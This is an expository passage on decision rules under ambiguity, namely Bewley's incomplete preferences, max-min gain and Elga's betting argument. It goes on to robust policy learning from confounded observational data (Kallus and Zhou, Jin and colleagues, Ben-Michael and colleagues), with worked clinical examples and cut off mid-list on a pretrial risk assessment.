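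min over *p* in *P* of {E*ₚ*[*W*(*d*)] − E*ₚ*[*W*(*e*)]} ≥ 0.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) give the preference in this form in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*. The preference is transitive, so if *d* is at least as good as *e*, and *e* is at least as good as *f*, then *d* is at least as good as *f*.

Suppose *P* contains every distribution over the original clinic's two states. Option A beats current care under all of them, because it cures 2 more patients per 100 in both states. Option D and current care are incomparable, because D cures 31 more per 100 in State 2 but 9 fewer in State 1. D and A are also incomparable.

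D and current care are incomparable, not tied. Option A adds 2 recoveries to current care in both states, so it would be better than D if D and current care were tied, but it is not.

A clinic with these preferences might move from A to D, since it does not prefer A to D, and later from D to current care for the same reason. It would then cure 2 fewer patients per 100 than when it started, whichever state is true. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Bewley added the *inertia assumption* to prevent such inconsistent series of decisions. Under inertia, a person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it, so the clinic would have stayed with A.

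Inertia is a separate assumption because the incomplete preference does not itself favor the status quo. The preference leaves current care and D unranked, and would still leave them unranked if the clinic already used D.

Nakamura and Yanagita also describe an opposite approach, in which *d* is at least as good as *e* if at least one distribution in the set supports it. This makes every pair of options comparable, but the ranking is no longer transitive. For example, some distribution makes current care at least as good as D, and another makes D at least as good as A, but none makes current care at least as good as A.

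### What max-min gain adds

If *e* in the formula is the baseline, the left-hand side is the worst-case expected gain of *d*. So if ties go to the baseline, max-min gain and Bewley's theory with inertia both abandon the status quo exactly when some alternative is better under every distribution in *P*. If *P* contains every distribution, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the state where *d* gains least, which gives the state-by-state rule used so far.

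A smaller set makes more changes possible. Suppose the clinic believes that the probability of State 1 is between 0.1 and 0.6.

| Option | Expected recoveries at 0.1 | Expected recoveries at 0.6 | Lowest expected recoveries | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current care | 14 | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| A | 16 | 36 | 16 | 2 |
| C | 40.5 | 43 | 40.5 | 9 |
| D | 41 | 41 | 41 | 7 |

C and D now beat both current care and A under every distribution in the set. D is better than C at 0.1 and worse at 0.6, so the clinic cannot use Bewley's preference to choose between them. Max-min gain selects C, whose lowest expected gain is 9.

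For a fixed baseline, max-min gain never contradicts Bewley's preference. If one option has higher expected welfare than another under every distribution, its expected gain is also higher under every distribution, so its lowest expected gain is higher too.

However, the guarantee is weaker than before. C is better than current care on average under every distribution the clinic considers, but it cures 5 fewer patients per 100 if State 1 is true.

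Pure max-min has a version for sets of distributions, *max-min expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. It ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The ranking is complete and gives no special role to a status quo. With the figures above, it puts D first, because D's lowest expected result, 41, is the highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness but weaken *independence*, the standard axiom that a preference between two options must survive mixing each, in the same proportions, with any third option. Suppose one bet pays $1 in State 1 and another pays $1 in State 2, and a person knows nothing about the probabilities. The person may be indifferent between the bets but prefer half of each, which pays 50 cents for certain. Independence rules out this preference for hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the axiom only when the third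 option has the same result in every state.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) connect the two theories in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They use Bewley's preference to represent the choices a person could convince others are right, and a complete ranking to represent the choices the person must eventually make. They assume that whenever Bewley's preference ranks one option at least as high as another, the complete ranking does too. They also assume that the complete ranking places a guaranteed result at least as high as an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every distribution. Together with standard axioms, these assumptions imply that the complete ranking follows max-min expected utility, with the same set of distributions as Bewley's preference.

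When the evidence does not settle how Bewley's preference ranks two options, inertia therefore favours the status quo, while this kind of caution favours the option with a certain result. The two agree if the status quo has a known result, which is also when max-min gain and pure max-min agree.

### Deriving inertia from status quo bias

Bewley assumed inertia. Later theorists instead started from axioms about how someone with a status quo bias chooses and worked out what preferences those choices imply. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, did this for choice in general, with the standard theory of rational choice as a special case. In their model, a person has several ways of scoring the options and leaves the status quo only for an option that scores better on all of them. A tenant might refuse to move unless a new flat is better for both work and family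 life.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, carried the approach over to uncertainty. The theory gives a person one preference ranking for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. Besides continuity and a requirement to accept anything better in every state, Ortoleva assumes:

- **Status quo bias.** If a person would move from *f* to *g*, or would rank *g* at least as high as *f* with no status quo, then they strictly prefer *g* when *g* is the status quo.
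- **Status quo irrelevance.** If two options are both good enough to replace the status quo, they rank as they would without one. Someone choosing between a French and an Italian restaurant should not care that the default is eating pet food.
- **Independence for leaving the status quo.** Mixing the status quo and an alternative with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change whether the person would switch.

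Ortoleva proves that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when they act as if they had a set of distributions and left the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under all of them and better under some. Bewley's rule therefore follows from status quo bias. If several options meet this condition, the person chooses among them using the ranking they would have without a status quo. Under further axioms, that ranking is either expected utility with a single distribution from the set or max-min expected utility with a smaller set.

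Max-min gain has essentially the same condition for leaving the status quo, but it violates status quo irrelevance. With current care as the baseline, it ranks A above E, because their worst-case gains are 2 and 1. If current care cured 5 patients per 100 in State 2 instead of 10, A's gains would be 2 and 7 and E's would be 8 and 6, so E would rank first. The ranking reverses even though A and E are unchanged and both are safe in either case.

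This is a fair criticism of max-min gain. If the clinic uses a baseline only to prevent losses, it no longer needs the baseline once both options are safe. It could then choose between them by another criterion, such as minimax regret.

Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, studies a different requirement, that nobody should regret choosing an option once it becomes their new reference point. Max-min gain meets this requirement because updating the baseline does not by itself lead to a second change.

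A status quo can affect a decision even when it isn't chosen. Ortoleva illustrates this with a simple financial market, for which I have invented the figures here. A bond costs $95 and pays $100 for certain. A stock pays $150 in a good year and $50 in a bad one. With no status quo, an investor who cares only about average returns would use a probability of 0.5 for a good year. But the status quo is not to invest, and the investor leaves it only for an option that is better at every probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

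At 0.3, the stock's expected payoff is $80, so the investor buys it only below that price. The investor then chooses it over the bond, because its expected profit at 0.5 is more than $20, compared with the bond's $5. The stock must therefore offer an expected return of more than 25%, while the bond offers about 5%, even though the investor does not dislike risk. Under max-min gain, the stock would have to cost less than $75 for its worst-case profit to exceed the bond's.

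Experiments give these theories mixed support as descriptions of behaviour, though the findings do not show whether people should favour the status quo. In one that Ortoleva cites, researchers gave people a bet with unknown odds, and they tended to keep it even when they could exchange it for one with known odds. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports status quo bias when only one of the two options had unknown odds, whichever one it was, which Bewley's model does not predict. The paper suggests that people may keep what they have partly because the options are dissimilar.

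### Two bets that cannot lose together

Inertia stops the clinic from making a series of switches that leads to a certain loss, but it can also make the clinic miss a certain gain. The best-known example is in Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010).

Let *H* be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers Sally two bets, one immediately after the other. Bet 1 loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise. Sally knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about *H* in between, and cares only about money. Her evidence is so thin that she can say only that *p*, the probability of *H*, is between 0.1 and 0.8.

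The expected gains are

Bet 1: −10*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 25*p*, which is −5 at worst (*p* = 0.8);

Bet 2: 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10, which is −7.5 at worst (*p* = 0.1).

If Sally's baseline is not betting and she applies max-min gain to each offer separately, she refuses both. Yet together the bets would pay her $5 whether or not *H* is true.

The two bets can be treated as trades in a ticket that pays $25 if *H* is true. Accepting Bet 1 amounts to selling the ticket for $15, and accepting Bet 2 amounts to buying it for $10. The ticket's expected value is between $2.50 and $20, so Sally would not sell for less than $20 or pay more than $2.50. Between those prices she neither buys nor sells, even when she could buy at one price and sell at a higher one. She can therefore miss a certain profit of up to $17.50, which is the width of her probability range (0.7) times the $25 at stake.

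Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one bet, though not necessarily both, since someone confident of rain would do better to take Bet 2 alone. But refusing both is worse than accepting both whatever happens, and Sally can see this beforehand. A person with a single probability never refuses both, because Bet 1 is favourable when *p* is below 0.6 and Bet 2 when it is above 0.4, so at least one always is. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires a single probability for every claim, however thin the evidence.

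Max-min expected utility has the same problem as inertia in this example. It also leads Sally to refuse each bet, because refusing has a known result of zero. All-or-nothing minimax regret does better. It leads her to accept both bets, because the midpoints of their ranges of expected gain, 3.75 and 1.25, are positive. Elga objects that midpoint rules are too exact. At the midpoint of Sally's probability range, a ticket paying $100 if *H* is true is worth exactly $45, but he thinks evidence too vague to fix a probability should not fix a price either.

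A clinic could make Sally's mistake if separate committees approved its drugs. Suppose one drug gives 10 fewer recoveries per 100 patients if an illness is viral and 15 more if it is bacterial, another gives 15 more if it is viral and 10 fewer if it is bacterial, and their effects add up. Each committee would reject its drug because it might reduce recoveries, and the clinic would miss out on the 5 extra recoveries per 100 patients that the two drugs together would give in either case.

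### The replies and their costs

One reply is that refusing both bets is rational. Elga quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a person need not rely on the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. A defender can add that Sally ends up no worse off than her baseline, which is all that max-min gain promises. But she forgoes $5, and would forgo $50 over ten such pairs of bets.

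Sally could instead let each decision narrow her range. After refusing Bet 1, she would treat *p* as lying between 0.6 and 0.8, and so accept Bet 2. But she would be changing her opinion about the rain without any new evidence. Elga compares this to becoming confident that it will rain because you put on a poncho.

Sally could also refuse Bet 1 while planning to accept Bet 2. Elga compares her with someone who was only ever offered Bet 2. When Bet 2 arrives, both have the same beliefs and face the same possible wins and losses, so it is odd that only Sally must accept. Elga makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets is not. Some philosophers reply that people who stick to their plans do better at getting what they want.

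Max-min gain suggests a different plan. Since Sally knows about both offers, she can compare every combination before she begins.

| Plan | Result if *H* is true | Result if *H* is false | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only Bet 1 | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Accept only Bet 2 | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She accepts both and secures the $5. The same reasoning led a clinic to treat two patient groups together when it would have treated neither separately. To reason this way, however, she has to foresee later offers, and each further yes-or-no decision doubles the number of plans, so ten decisions give 1,024.

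The plan is also safe only if she completes it, and she may not if accepting Bet 1 changes her baseline. Apesteguia and Ballester discuss models in which each choice becomes the next reference point. If Sally updates her baseline this way, both options include Bet 1 when she considers Bet 2, so Bet 1 cancels out. Bet 2 still has a worst-case gain of −7.5, so she refuses it and is left with Bet 1 alone, which could be worse than not betting.

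If she keeps her original baseline of no bets and counts Bet 1 towards her total, holding Bet 1 alone gives −5 and holding both bets gives 5, so she accepts Bet 2. Because she can foresee this, she also accepts Bet 1. She can do this without making a promise to herself or changing her opinions. If she had refused Bet 1, she would treat Bet 2 just as someone who had never heard of Bet 1 would, so Elga's comparison does not count against her.

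This seems the best of the replies, but it gives up something that made max-min gain attractive. The flu outbreak did equal damage under every option, including the baseline, so it did not affect the clinic's choice. Bet 1 also adds the same amount whether or not Sally accepts Bet 2, but it now changes her decision because her original baseline does not include it. A clinic following this approach would have to record every change since it set its baseline and judge each new proposal together with all of them.

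Other philosophers also reject Elga's conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, responds to the principle about sequences of choices that Elga's argument depends on.

Unlike Sally, a clinic usually learns something between decisions. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers people who update a set of distributions when information arrives, then use max-min expected utility to compare options that Bewley's preference leaves unranked. Their later choices can conflict with their earlier ones. To prevent this, the paper proposes replacing the original preference with a more incomplete one. A clinic that relies on inertia would then keep the status quo more often.

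## Observational data with hidden confounding

In most of the clinic's examples, the possible states were given. An analyst usually has to work them out from data, and often the only data are records of how doctors treated earlier patients. These records can mislead if an unrecorded factor affected both which patients received a treatment and how well they did. Statisticians call this *hidden confounding*.

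Suppose a clinic has records of 300 patients. Half of them take good care of their health, but the clinic did not record which half. The careful patients are more likely to recover and also more likely to ask for a new drug.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Had current care | Of these, recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 100 | 84 (84%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Others | 50 | 12 (24%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
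| All | 150 | 96 (64%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by 6 percentage points in each group. But the clinic sees only the bottom row, where the recovery rate is 14 points higher among patients who took the drug.

Records of 3 million similar patients would show the same percentages. To correct the comparison, the clinic would need to know how a patient's chance of getting the drug depended on how well that patient would do with it. As Kallus and colleagues note, the clinic could not estimate this from any amount of data.

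Hidden confounding may explain why hormone therapy seemed to protect against heart disease in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative but not in its trial. According to Kallus and Zhou, much of the discussion attributes the difference to the women who chose the therapy having healthy habits, such as exercise and a good diet. Hidden confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is, for example when doctors prescribe it mainly to the sickest patients.

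### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

An ordinary analysis assumes no hidden confounding. Worst-case bounds allow any amount of it, but the resulting range for a treatment effect always includes zero. Kallus and Zhou's method allows a limited amount.

The analyst first estimates each patient's *recorded chance* of treatment, the share of patients with the same recorded characteristics who were treated. In the example this is 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1.

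The analyst then chooses a number Γ, at least 1, that limits how far hidden factors could have shifted those odds:

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of treatment) / (recorded odds of treatment) ≤ Γ.

This is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a patient's true odds could be anywhere from half to twice the recorded odds. Lei and colleagues used Γ differently, to limit how unrepresentative a trial's participants could be.

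The limit on the odds gives a range of weights for each patient. A patient who had a one-in-three chance of getting the treatment they received stands for three patients, so the correct weight is 1 divided by that chance. If *w* is the weight based on the recorded chance, the true weight lies between

1 + (*w* − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(*w* − 1).

For a recorded chance of 0.5, *w* is 2. With Γ = 2, the weight is therefore between 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 + 2 = 3. These limits correspond to true chances of two in three and one in three, which are the chances that careful patients and others had of taking the drug. With the correct weights, the recovery rate under the drug is

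(84 × 1.5 + 12 × 3) / 300 = 54%.

The same correction for current care gives 60%, which shows the 6-point harm. The range of possible weights is wider for patients who received an unusual treatment. If the recorded chance of receiving it was 0.1, the weight could be anywhere from 5.5 to 19.

### Finding the least favourable weights

The clinic does not know who was careful, so it cannot use the correct weights. It has to look for the weights that make a new policy look worst against the baseline. Suppose the baseline is current care for everyone and the new policy is the drug for everyone. The least favourable weights for patients who took the drug are 1.5 if they recovered and 3 if they did not:

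(96 × 1.5) / (96 × 1.5 + 54 × 3) = 144/306 = 47.1%.

For patients on current care the weights are reversed, which gives 225/337.5 = 66.7%. The worst-case gain is 47.1 − 66.7 = −19.6 points, so the clinic keeps current care, whereas an ordinary analysis would have led it to adopt the harmful drug.

Kallus and Zhou prove that the least favourable weights always follow a cut-off within each treatment group. Patients who add less to the gain than the cut-off get their highest possible weight, and those who add more get their lowest. The computer therefore only has to sort the patients in each group by how much they add and find the cut-off.

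The last step is to choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain. For policies that set each person's chance of treatment with a formula, an algorithm finds the least favourable weights, adjusts the policy to do better against them, and repeats. This search can miss the best policy, so Kallus and Zhou start it from several random points. If every resulting policy has a negative worst-case gain, they keep the baseline. They measure outcomes as losses, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.

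The calculation *normalises* the weights by dividing by their total. If it divided by the 300 patients instead, the result would depend on whether the clinic counted recoveries or failures. The worst-case gain would be 48 − 75 = −27 points when counting recoveries and −(54 − 37.5) = −16.5 when counting failures. With normalised weights it is −19.6 either way. Kallus and Zhou normalise because confounding that changes all the weights in the same proportion should not affect the choice of policy.

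Without hidden confounding, each patient would have one possible weight, so the baseline's welfare would be known and the choice of baseline would not matter. When the weights can vary, the least favourable ones depend on which policies the clinic is comparing. If the clinic already gave everyone the drug, the worst-case gain from stopping would be 33.3 − 78.0 = −44.7 points, so it would continue.

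Kallus and Zhou also offer a less cautious version, which limits both the shift in each patient's weight and the average shift across patients. This suits a clinic that thinks hidden factors strongly influenced treatment in only a few cases.

### The hormone-therapy study

The Women's Health Initiative included both an observational study and a trial, so Kallus and Zhou could develop policies from the observational records and check them against the trial. They used complete records for 48,458 women in the observational study and 13,594 in the trial. The treatment was a combination of oestrogen and progestin, and the baseline was to treat no one.

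The outcome was partly artificial. Kallus and Zhou took each woman's systolic blood pressure and, if she had received hormones, subtracted a fixed amount to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. They repeated the analysis with 15 different amounts between 0.50 and 1.50 points. The study therefore tests the method in realistic conditions but does not show who should take hormones.

The table gives a selection of the robust policies' gains over treating no one, as estimated from the trial.

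| Benefit added to treatment | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.15 | Γ = 1.28 | Γ = 7.4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.79 | −0.86 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1.21 | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0 |

Kallus and Zhou compared these policies with two ordinary methods, one that reweighted the records using the recorded chances and one that predicted each woman's treatment effect. With a benefit of 0.93, both did worse than treating no one, while the robust policy's gain reached 0.47 at Γ = 1.20. The paper plots the ordinary methods' results but does not list the numbers. However, it describes the robust policy at Γ = 1.05 as essentially assuming no hidden confounding, so the results at that setting are a rough guide to how ordinary methods perform. Policies at Γ = 1.05 were worse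 than treating no one for 11 of the 15 benefit values, compared with 3 of the 15 at Γ = 1.15.

When the benefit was large, treating most women was a good policy, so the ordinary reweighting method did better than a robust policy that had returned to the baseline. For moderate benefits, the robust policies tended to treat younger women. This fits a clinical explanation that Kallus and Zhou describe, in which oestrogen may slow early artery disease but worsen established disease.

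The robust policies were not reliably safe in this test. With a benefit of 1.43, for example, raising Γ from 1.15 to 1.28 turned a gain of 0.21 into a loss of 0.51. Kallus and Zhou give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the swings may be due to chance. The true confounding may also have been stronger than Γ allowed.

### Exact and loose bounds

Jin and colleagues argue that Kallus and Zhou's method is too conservative because its ambiguity set includes weights that cannot be right. In the 300-patient example, the patients who took the drug represent all 300, so their correct weights must add up to 300, but the least favourable weights add up to 306. Dividing by 306 has the same effect as using weights of about 1.47 and 2.94, and 1.47 is below the permitted minimum of 1.5.

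If the clinic requires a total weight of 300, the patients who took the drug and did not recover can have a weight of at most 2.89. The lowest possible recovery rate under the drug rises from 47.1% to 48%, and the highest possible rate under current care falls from 66.7% to 62.5%. The worst-case gain is then −14.5 percentage points instead of −19.6.

Jin and colleagues require the weights to have the right total within every group of people who share the same recorded characteristics. Suppose young patients usually recover on the drug and old patients usually do not. Kallus and Zhou's calculation can give high weights to all the old patients and low weights to all the young ones, as if the clinic had more old patients than its records show. The stricter requirement prevents this and makes the bounds exact, meaning that no narrower range is valid given the same data and the same Γ.

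Their second improvement reduces the effect of errors in estimating the recorded chances. In Kallus and Zhou's method, these errors affect the result directly, so they must shrink quickly, roughly halving each time the sample becomes four times as large. Jin and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main effect of the errors. Their method still works if halving the errors takes almost sixteen times as much data, so analysts can use flexible machine-learning methods that learn more slowly.

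They tested the method on simulated samples of 2,000 people in which the true Γ was about 4.5. An ordinary method treated 95% of people. As the assumed Γ rose, the share treated fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method and more gradually under max-min gain with exact bounds. Average welfare under max-min gain peaked at an assumed Γ of about 2.7, well below the true value. Max-min gain produced higher average welfare than pure max-min when the assumed Γ was below the true value, and lower average welfare when the assumed Γ was above it. The guarantee requires an assumed Γ at least as large as the true one, so securing it in this simulation meant somewhat lower average welfare than at the peak.

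*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* tests another method based on exact bounds. The table shows average gains over random treatment assignment in the paper's simulations, where both robust methods used the correct Γ.

| True Γ | Ordinary method | Kallus and Zhou | Method with exact bounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
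| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The exact method did much better when confounding was strong, but its better bounds may not be the only reason. It maximised worst-case welfare, whereas Kallus and Zhou's method maximises worst-case gain and returns to its baseline as Γ rises. The paper describes the two aims as equivalent, and they are for the bound it derives, which combines the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. But using that bound amounts to the separate-ranges test, which can lead to a different choice from max-min gain.

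### Job training and preschool places

Jin and colleagues applied both criteria to data on 9,223 applicants to a job-training programme in the United States, part of the same national study that D'Adamo used. The study's researchers chose at random who was eligible, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment. Those who took part may have been more motivated or had fewer problems with childcare, health or transport. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus a cost of $1,216 for each participant, and policies could use only education and previous earnings.

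| Criterion | Assumption | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary analysis | Γ = 1 | Nearly everyone |
| Max-min gain over no training | Γ of 1.5 or more | Almost no one |
| Pure max-min | Γ of 2.5 or more | About 5% |
| Minimax regret | Bounds based on random eligibility | About 96% |

Max-min gain enrolled almost no one because the lower limit of the effect was below zero for nearly every applicant. Jin and colleagues therefore concentrated on pure max-min. With Γ = 2, it enrolled people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. They present this as a more selective alternative to training nearly everyone. However, their procedure for setting Γ gave 4.5 for pure max-min, and at that level the policy would enroll hardly anyone.

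Applicants in the study could decide whether to take part, so the status quo was individual choice rather than training everyone or no one. Jin and colleagues also tried a version of pure max-min that could leave the decision to the applicant. With Γ = 1.5, it did so for 98.5% of applicants. The welfare of this status quo is known because the data show how applicants fare when they choose for themselves. Pure max-min and max-min gain over that baseline are therefore the same rule here. Individual choice seems a better baseline than training no one, since nobody had proposed a ban on training.

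The second application was to Head Start, a preschool programme for children from low-income families in the United States. The data covered 3,826 children, of whom 755 had attended Head Start, 2,020 had attended another preschool and 1,051 had attended none. The outcome was a vocabulary score. Jin and colleagues used only pure max-min here, so the results do not show what max-min gain would do.

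An ordinary analysis assigned no children to Head Start. With Γ = 3.6, pure max-min assigned 7.6% of children to Head Start and most of the others to no preschool. The children it assigned to Head Start came from poorer families and had mothers with low aptitude test scores. Jin and colleagues point out that this fits the programme's purpose, but the fit does not confirm that these children would benefit most. When the policy could leave the choice to families, it did so for about 96% of them at any Γ of 2 or more.

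### Setting Γ

Analysts cannot estimate Γ from the data, because it describes factors that nobody recorded. They often remove one recorded characteristic at a time and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. They then judge whether a hidden factor could matter as much as the recorded ones.

In the hormone study, removing most characteristics changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but removing age changed them more. Kallus and Zhou concluded that a policy should be safe for a Γ of up to 1.2 if no hidden factor was as important as age. For Head Start, Jin and colleagues used the most influential characteristic, family income, which gave 3.6. If they had set aside income, as Kallus and Zhou set aside age, the value would have been about 2.6. The result therefore depends on which recorded characteristic the analyst considers a fair comparison.

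For job training, Jin and colleagues instead chose Γ using the random offer of eligibility, which gives lower limits for the effect of training without any assumption about Γ. They raised Γ until the lower limits based on it were at least as cautious as those from the offer for 80% of applicants. For max-min gain, this gave Γ = 2.5.

Setting Γ too low removes the safety guarantee, because the true state may then lie outside the ambiguity set. With Γ = 1.2 in the 300-patient example, the weights range from 1.83 to 2.2, and Kallus and Zhou's calculation gives a worst-case gain of about 5 recoveries per 100 patients. The clinic would therefore switch to the drug, and would get 6 fewer recoveries per 100 patients as a result.

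Setting Γ too high is safe, but the clinic may then keep a poor baseline. To compare these risks, Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing a policy with one value of Γ and calculating its worst-case gain under other values. In the hormone study, a policy based on Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true limit was between 1.1 and 1.2. By the same calculation, a policy based on Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little potential gain if confounding was weaker. However, the calculation uses only the observational records. In the trial, the policies based on Γ = 1.15 did worse than the baseline for 3 of the 15 benefits.

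Jin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several values of Γ. Reporting the value at which the decision changes is also useful. In the 300-patient example, the clinic would adopt the drug if Γ were below about 1.3 and keep current care above that. Doctors may find it easier to judge whether hidden factors could have shifted the odds of treatment by 30% than to choose an exact value for Γ.

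## Improving a fixed rule that was never varied

When a fixed rule decides who is treated, the records may contain no similar patients who received different treatments. Records with hidden confounding at least include such patients. Suppose a clinic gives a drug to every patient with a severity score of 5 or more and to nobody else. Its records then contain no treated patients with a score of 4 and no untreated patients with a score of 5. Many official rules work this way. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite eligibility for food assistance in the United States and the score used to allocate liver transplants.

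The clinic knows exactly why each patient did or did not get the drug, so there is no hidden confounding. But it cannot reweight its records as before, because patients with a score of 4 had no chance of getting the drug and no treated patient can represent them. According to the *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"*, an analyst who counts the missing outcomes as zero will get the existing rule back, as long as a good outcome is worth more than the treatment costs.

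The analyst could instead fit a curve to the observed outcomes and extend it past the cut-off. The appendix tests this on simulated people with scores from 0 to 9, where the baseline treats everyone who scores 5 or more. Each curve was flexible enough to match all five observed averages, so nothing constrained its shape past the cut-off. The resulting policies had much lower welfare than the baseline.

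### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

Ben-Michael and colleagues divide a policy's welfare into an observed part and an unobserved part. The data show the outcomes of people who would get the same action under the new policy as under the baseline. For everyone else, the outcome under the new action is missing. If *m*(*a*, *x*) is the average outcome of people with characteristics *x* under action *a*, then

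gain of *d* = average of [*m*(*d*(*x*), *x*) − *m*(*b*(*x*), *x*)],

where people whose action stays the same contribute zero. The second term is always known, because everyone in the data received the baseline's action, so max-min gain and pure max-min pick the same policy.

The first term needs an assumption. One option is a *Lipschitz* limit, which restricts how much average outcomes can differ between people with similar scores:

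|*m*(*a*, *x*) − *m*(*a*, *x*′)| ≤ λ × |*x* − *x*′|.

The limit applies to each action separately, so outcomes can still jump at the score where treatment begins. To find the lowest possible outcome of an action at a score where it was never tried, the analyst takes the outcome at each score where it was tried, subtracts λ times the distance between the two scores, and keeps the highest result.

The invented figures below illustrate this for the clinic with the severity score. The clinic has the same number of patients at each score from 0 to 9, and 48 in 100 recover overall. At a score of 5, 50 in 100 recover with the drug. The clinic assumes that recoveries change by at most 6 per 100 for each point on the scale.

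| Severity score | Recoveries without the drug (observed) | Possible recoveries with the drug | Worst-case gain from treating | True gain from treating |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 39 | 44 to 56 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 45 | 38 to 62 | −7 | 8 |
| 2 | 51 | 32 to 68 | −19 | −1 |

Each score covers a tenth of the patients. In the worst case, lowering the cut-off to 4 gains 5/10 = 0.5 recoveries per 100 patients overall, and lowering it to 3 gains (5 − 7)/10 = −0.2. The clinic therefore lowers it to 4. The true gain is 1.2 recoveries per 100 patients, or 2.5% of 48. A cut-off of 3 would have gained 2.0, or 4.2%, but the clinic cannot tell whether the drug helps patients with a score of 3.

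Raising the cut-off would be a mistake in every state. Among patients with a score of 5, at most 39 + 6 = 45 in 100 would recover without the drug, compared with 50 now.

The choice of λ can change the decision. If the clinic allowed for recoveries changing by more than 11 per point, the drug might cure fewer than 39 in 100 patients with a score of 4, and the clinic would keep its old cut-off.

### What safety can cost

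The supplemental appendix gives a limit on how much welfare a safe policy can miss. Let *d*\* be the best policy in the class and *d* the one with the largest worst-case gain. If the truth is in the ambiguity set, then

*W*(*d*\*) − *W*(*d*) ≤ *u* × width,

where *u* is the value of one good outcome. The width is the difference between the highest and lowest average outcomes that the ambiguity set allows for people whom *d*\* would treat differently from the baseline, with everyone else counting as zero.

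Because *d* has the best worst case, its worst-case welfare is at least that of *d*\*. The true welfare of *d* is at least its own worst-case welfare, so it is also at least the worst-case welfare of *d*\*. The shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the true and worst-case welfare of *d*\*, which is at most the width.

In the clinic's example, the best policy changes treatment at scores 4 and 3, where the ranges of possible recoveries are 12 and 24 per 100 wide, respectively. The width is (12 + 24)/10 = 3.6 recoveries per 100 patients. This is a loose bound on the actual shortfall, which is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The range at each score grows with λ and with distance from the cut-off, so the safe policy may fall far short when the best policy would change treatment for many people far from the cut-off. If the baseline is already the best policy, the width is zero.

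A clinic does not know the best policy, so Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest calculating the width for every policy in the class and reporting the largest. In the example, the largest width is 18 recoveries per 100, which comes from treating everyone or no one. When the largest width is large, the data may not support any change, although a particular change may still be safe.

### Rules that combine several characteristics

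Some rules combine several yes-or-no characteristics instead of using a single score. For example, a clinic might give a drug only to patients who are over 60 and diabetic.

| Patients | Treatment now | Recoveries per 100 |
|---|---|---:|
| Neither | No drug | 70 |
| Over 60 only | No drug | 60 |
| Diabetic only | No drug | 55 |
| Both | Drug | 40 |

Without an assumption, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the patients in each group might recover under the treatment they did not get. Any change could therefore do serious harm, so the clinic keeps its current rule.

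Now suppose the clinic assumes that the effects of age and diabetes on untreated patients add up. Being over 60 lowers recoveries by 10 per 100 and diabetes lowers them by 15, so 70 − 10 − 15 = 45 in 100 patients with both would recover without the drug. That is 5 more than recover with it, so the clinic should stop giving them the drug. But if the combined effect is larger than the sum, and only 35 would recover untreated, stopping the drug leads to 5 fewer recoveries per 100 of these patients.

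Even with this assumption, the clinic learns nothing about giving the drug to the other three groups. It has seen treated patients in only one group, so it cannot separate the effects of age and diabetes on treated patients. A rule's structure can therefore make it possible to learn about stopping a treatment but not about extending it.

### Advice to judges in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the Public Safety Assessment, which advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people who are awaiting trial. It uses a person's age, current charge and record to produce three results:

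- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date;
- a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime;
- a flag for the risk of a new violent crime, which applies to anyone with 4 or more points.

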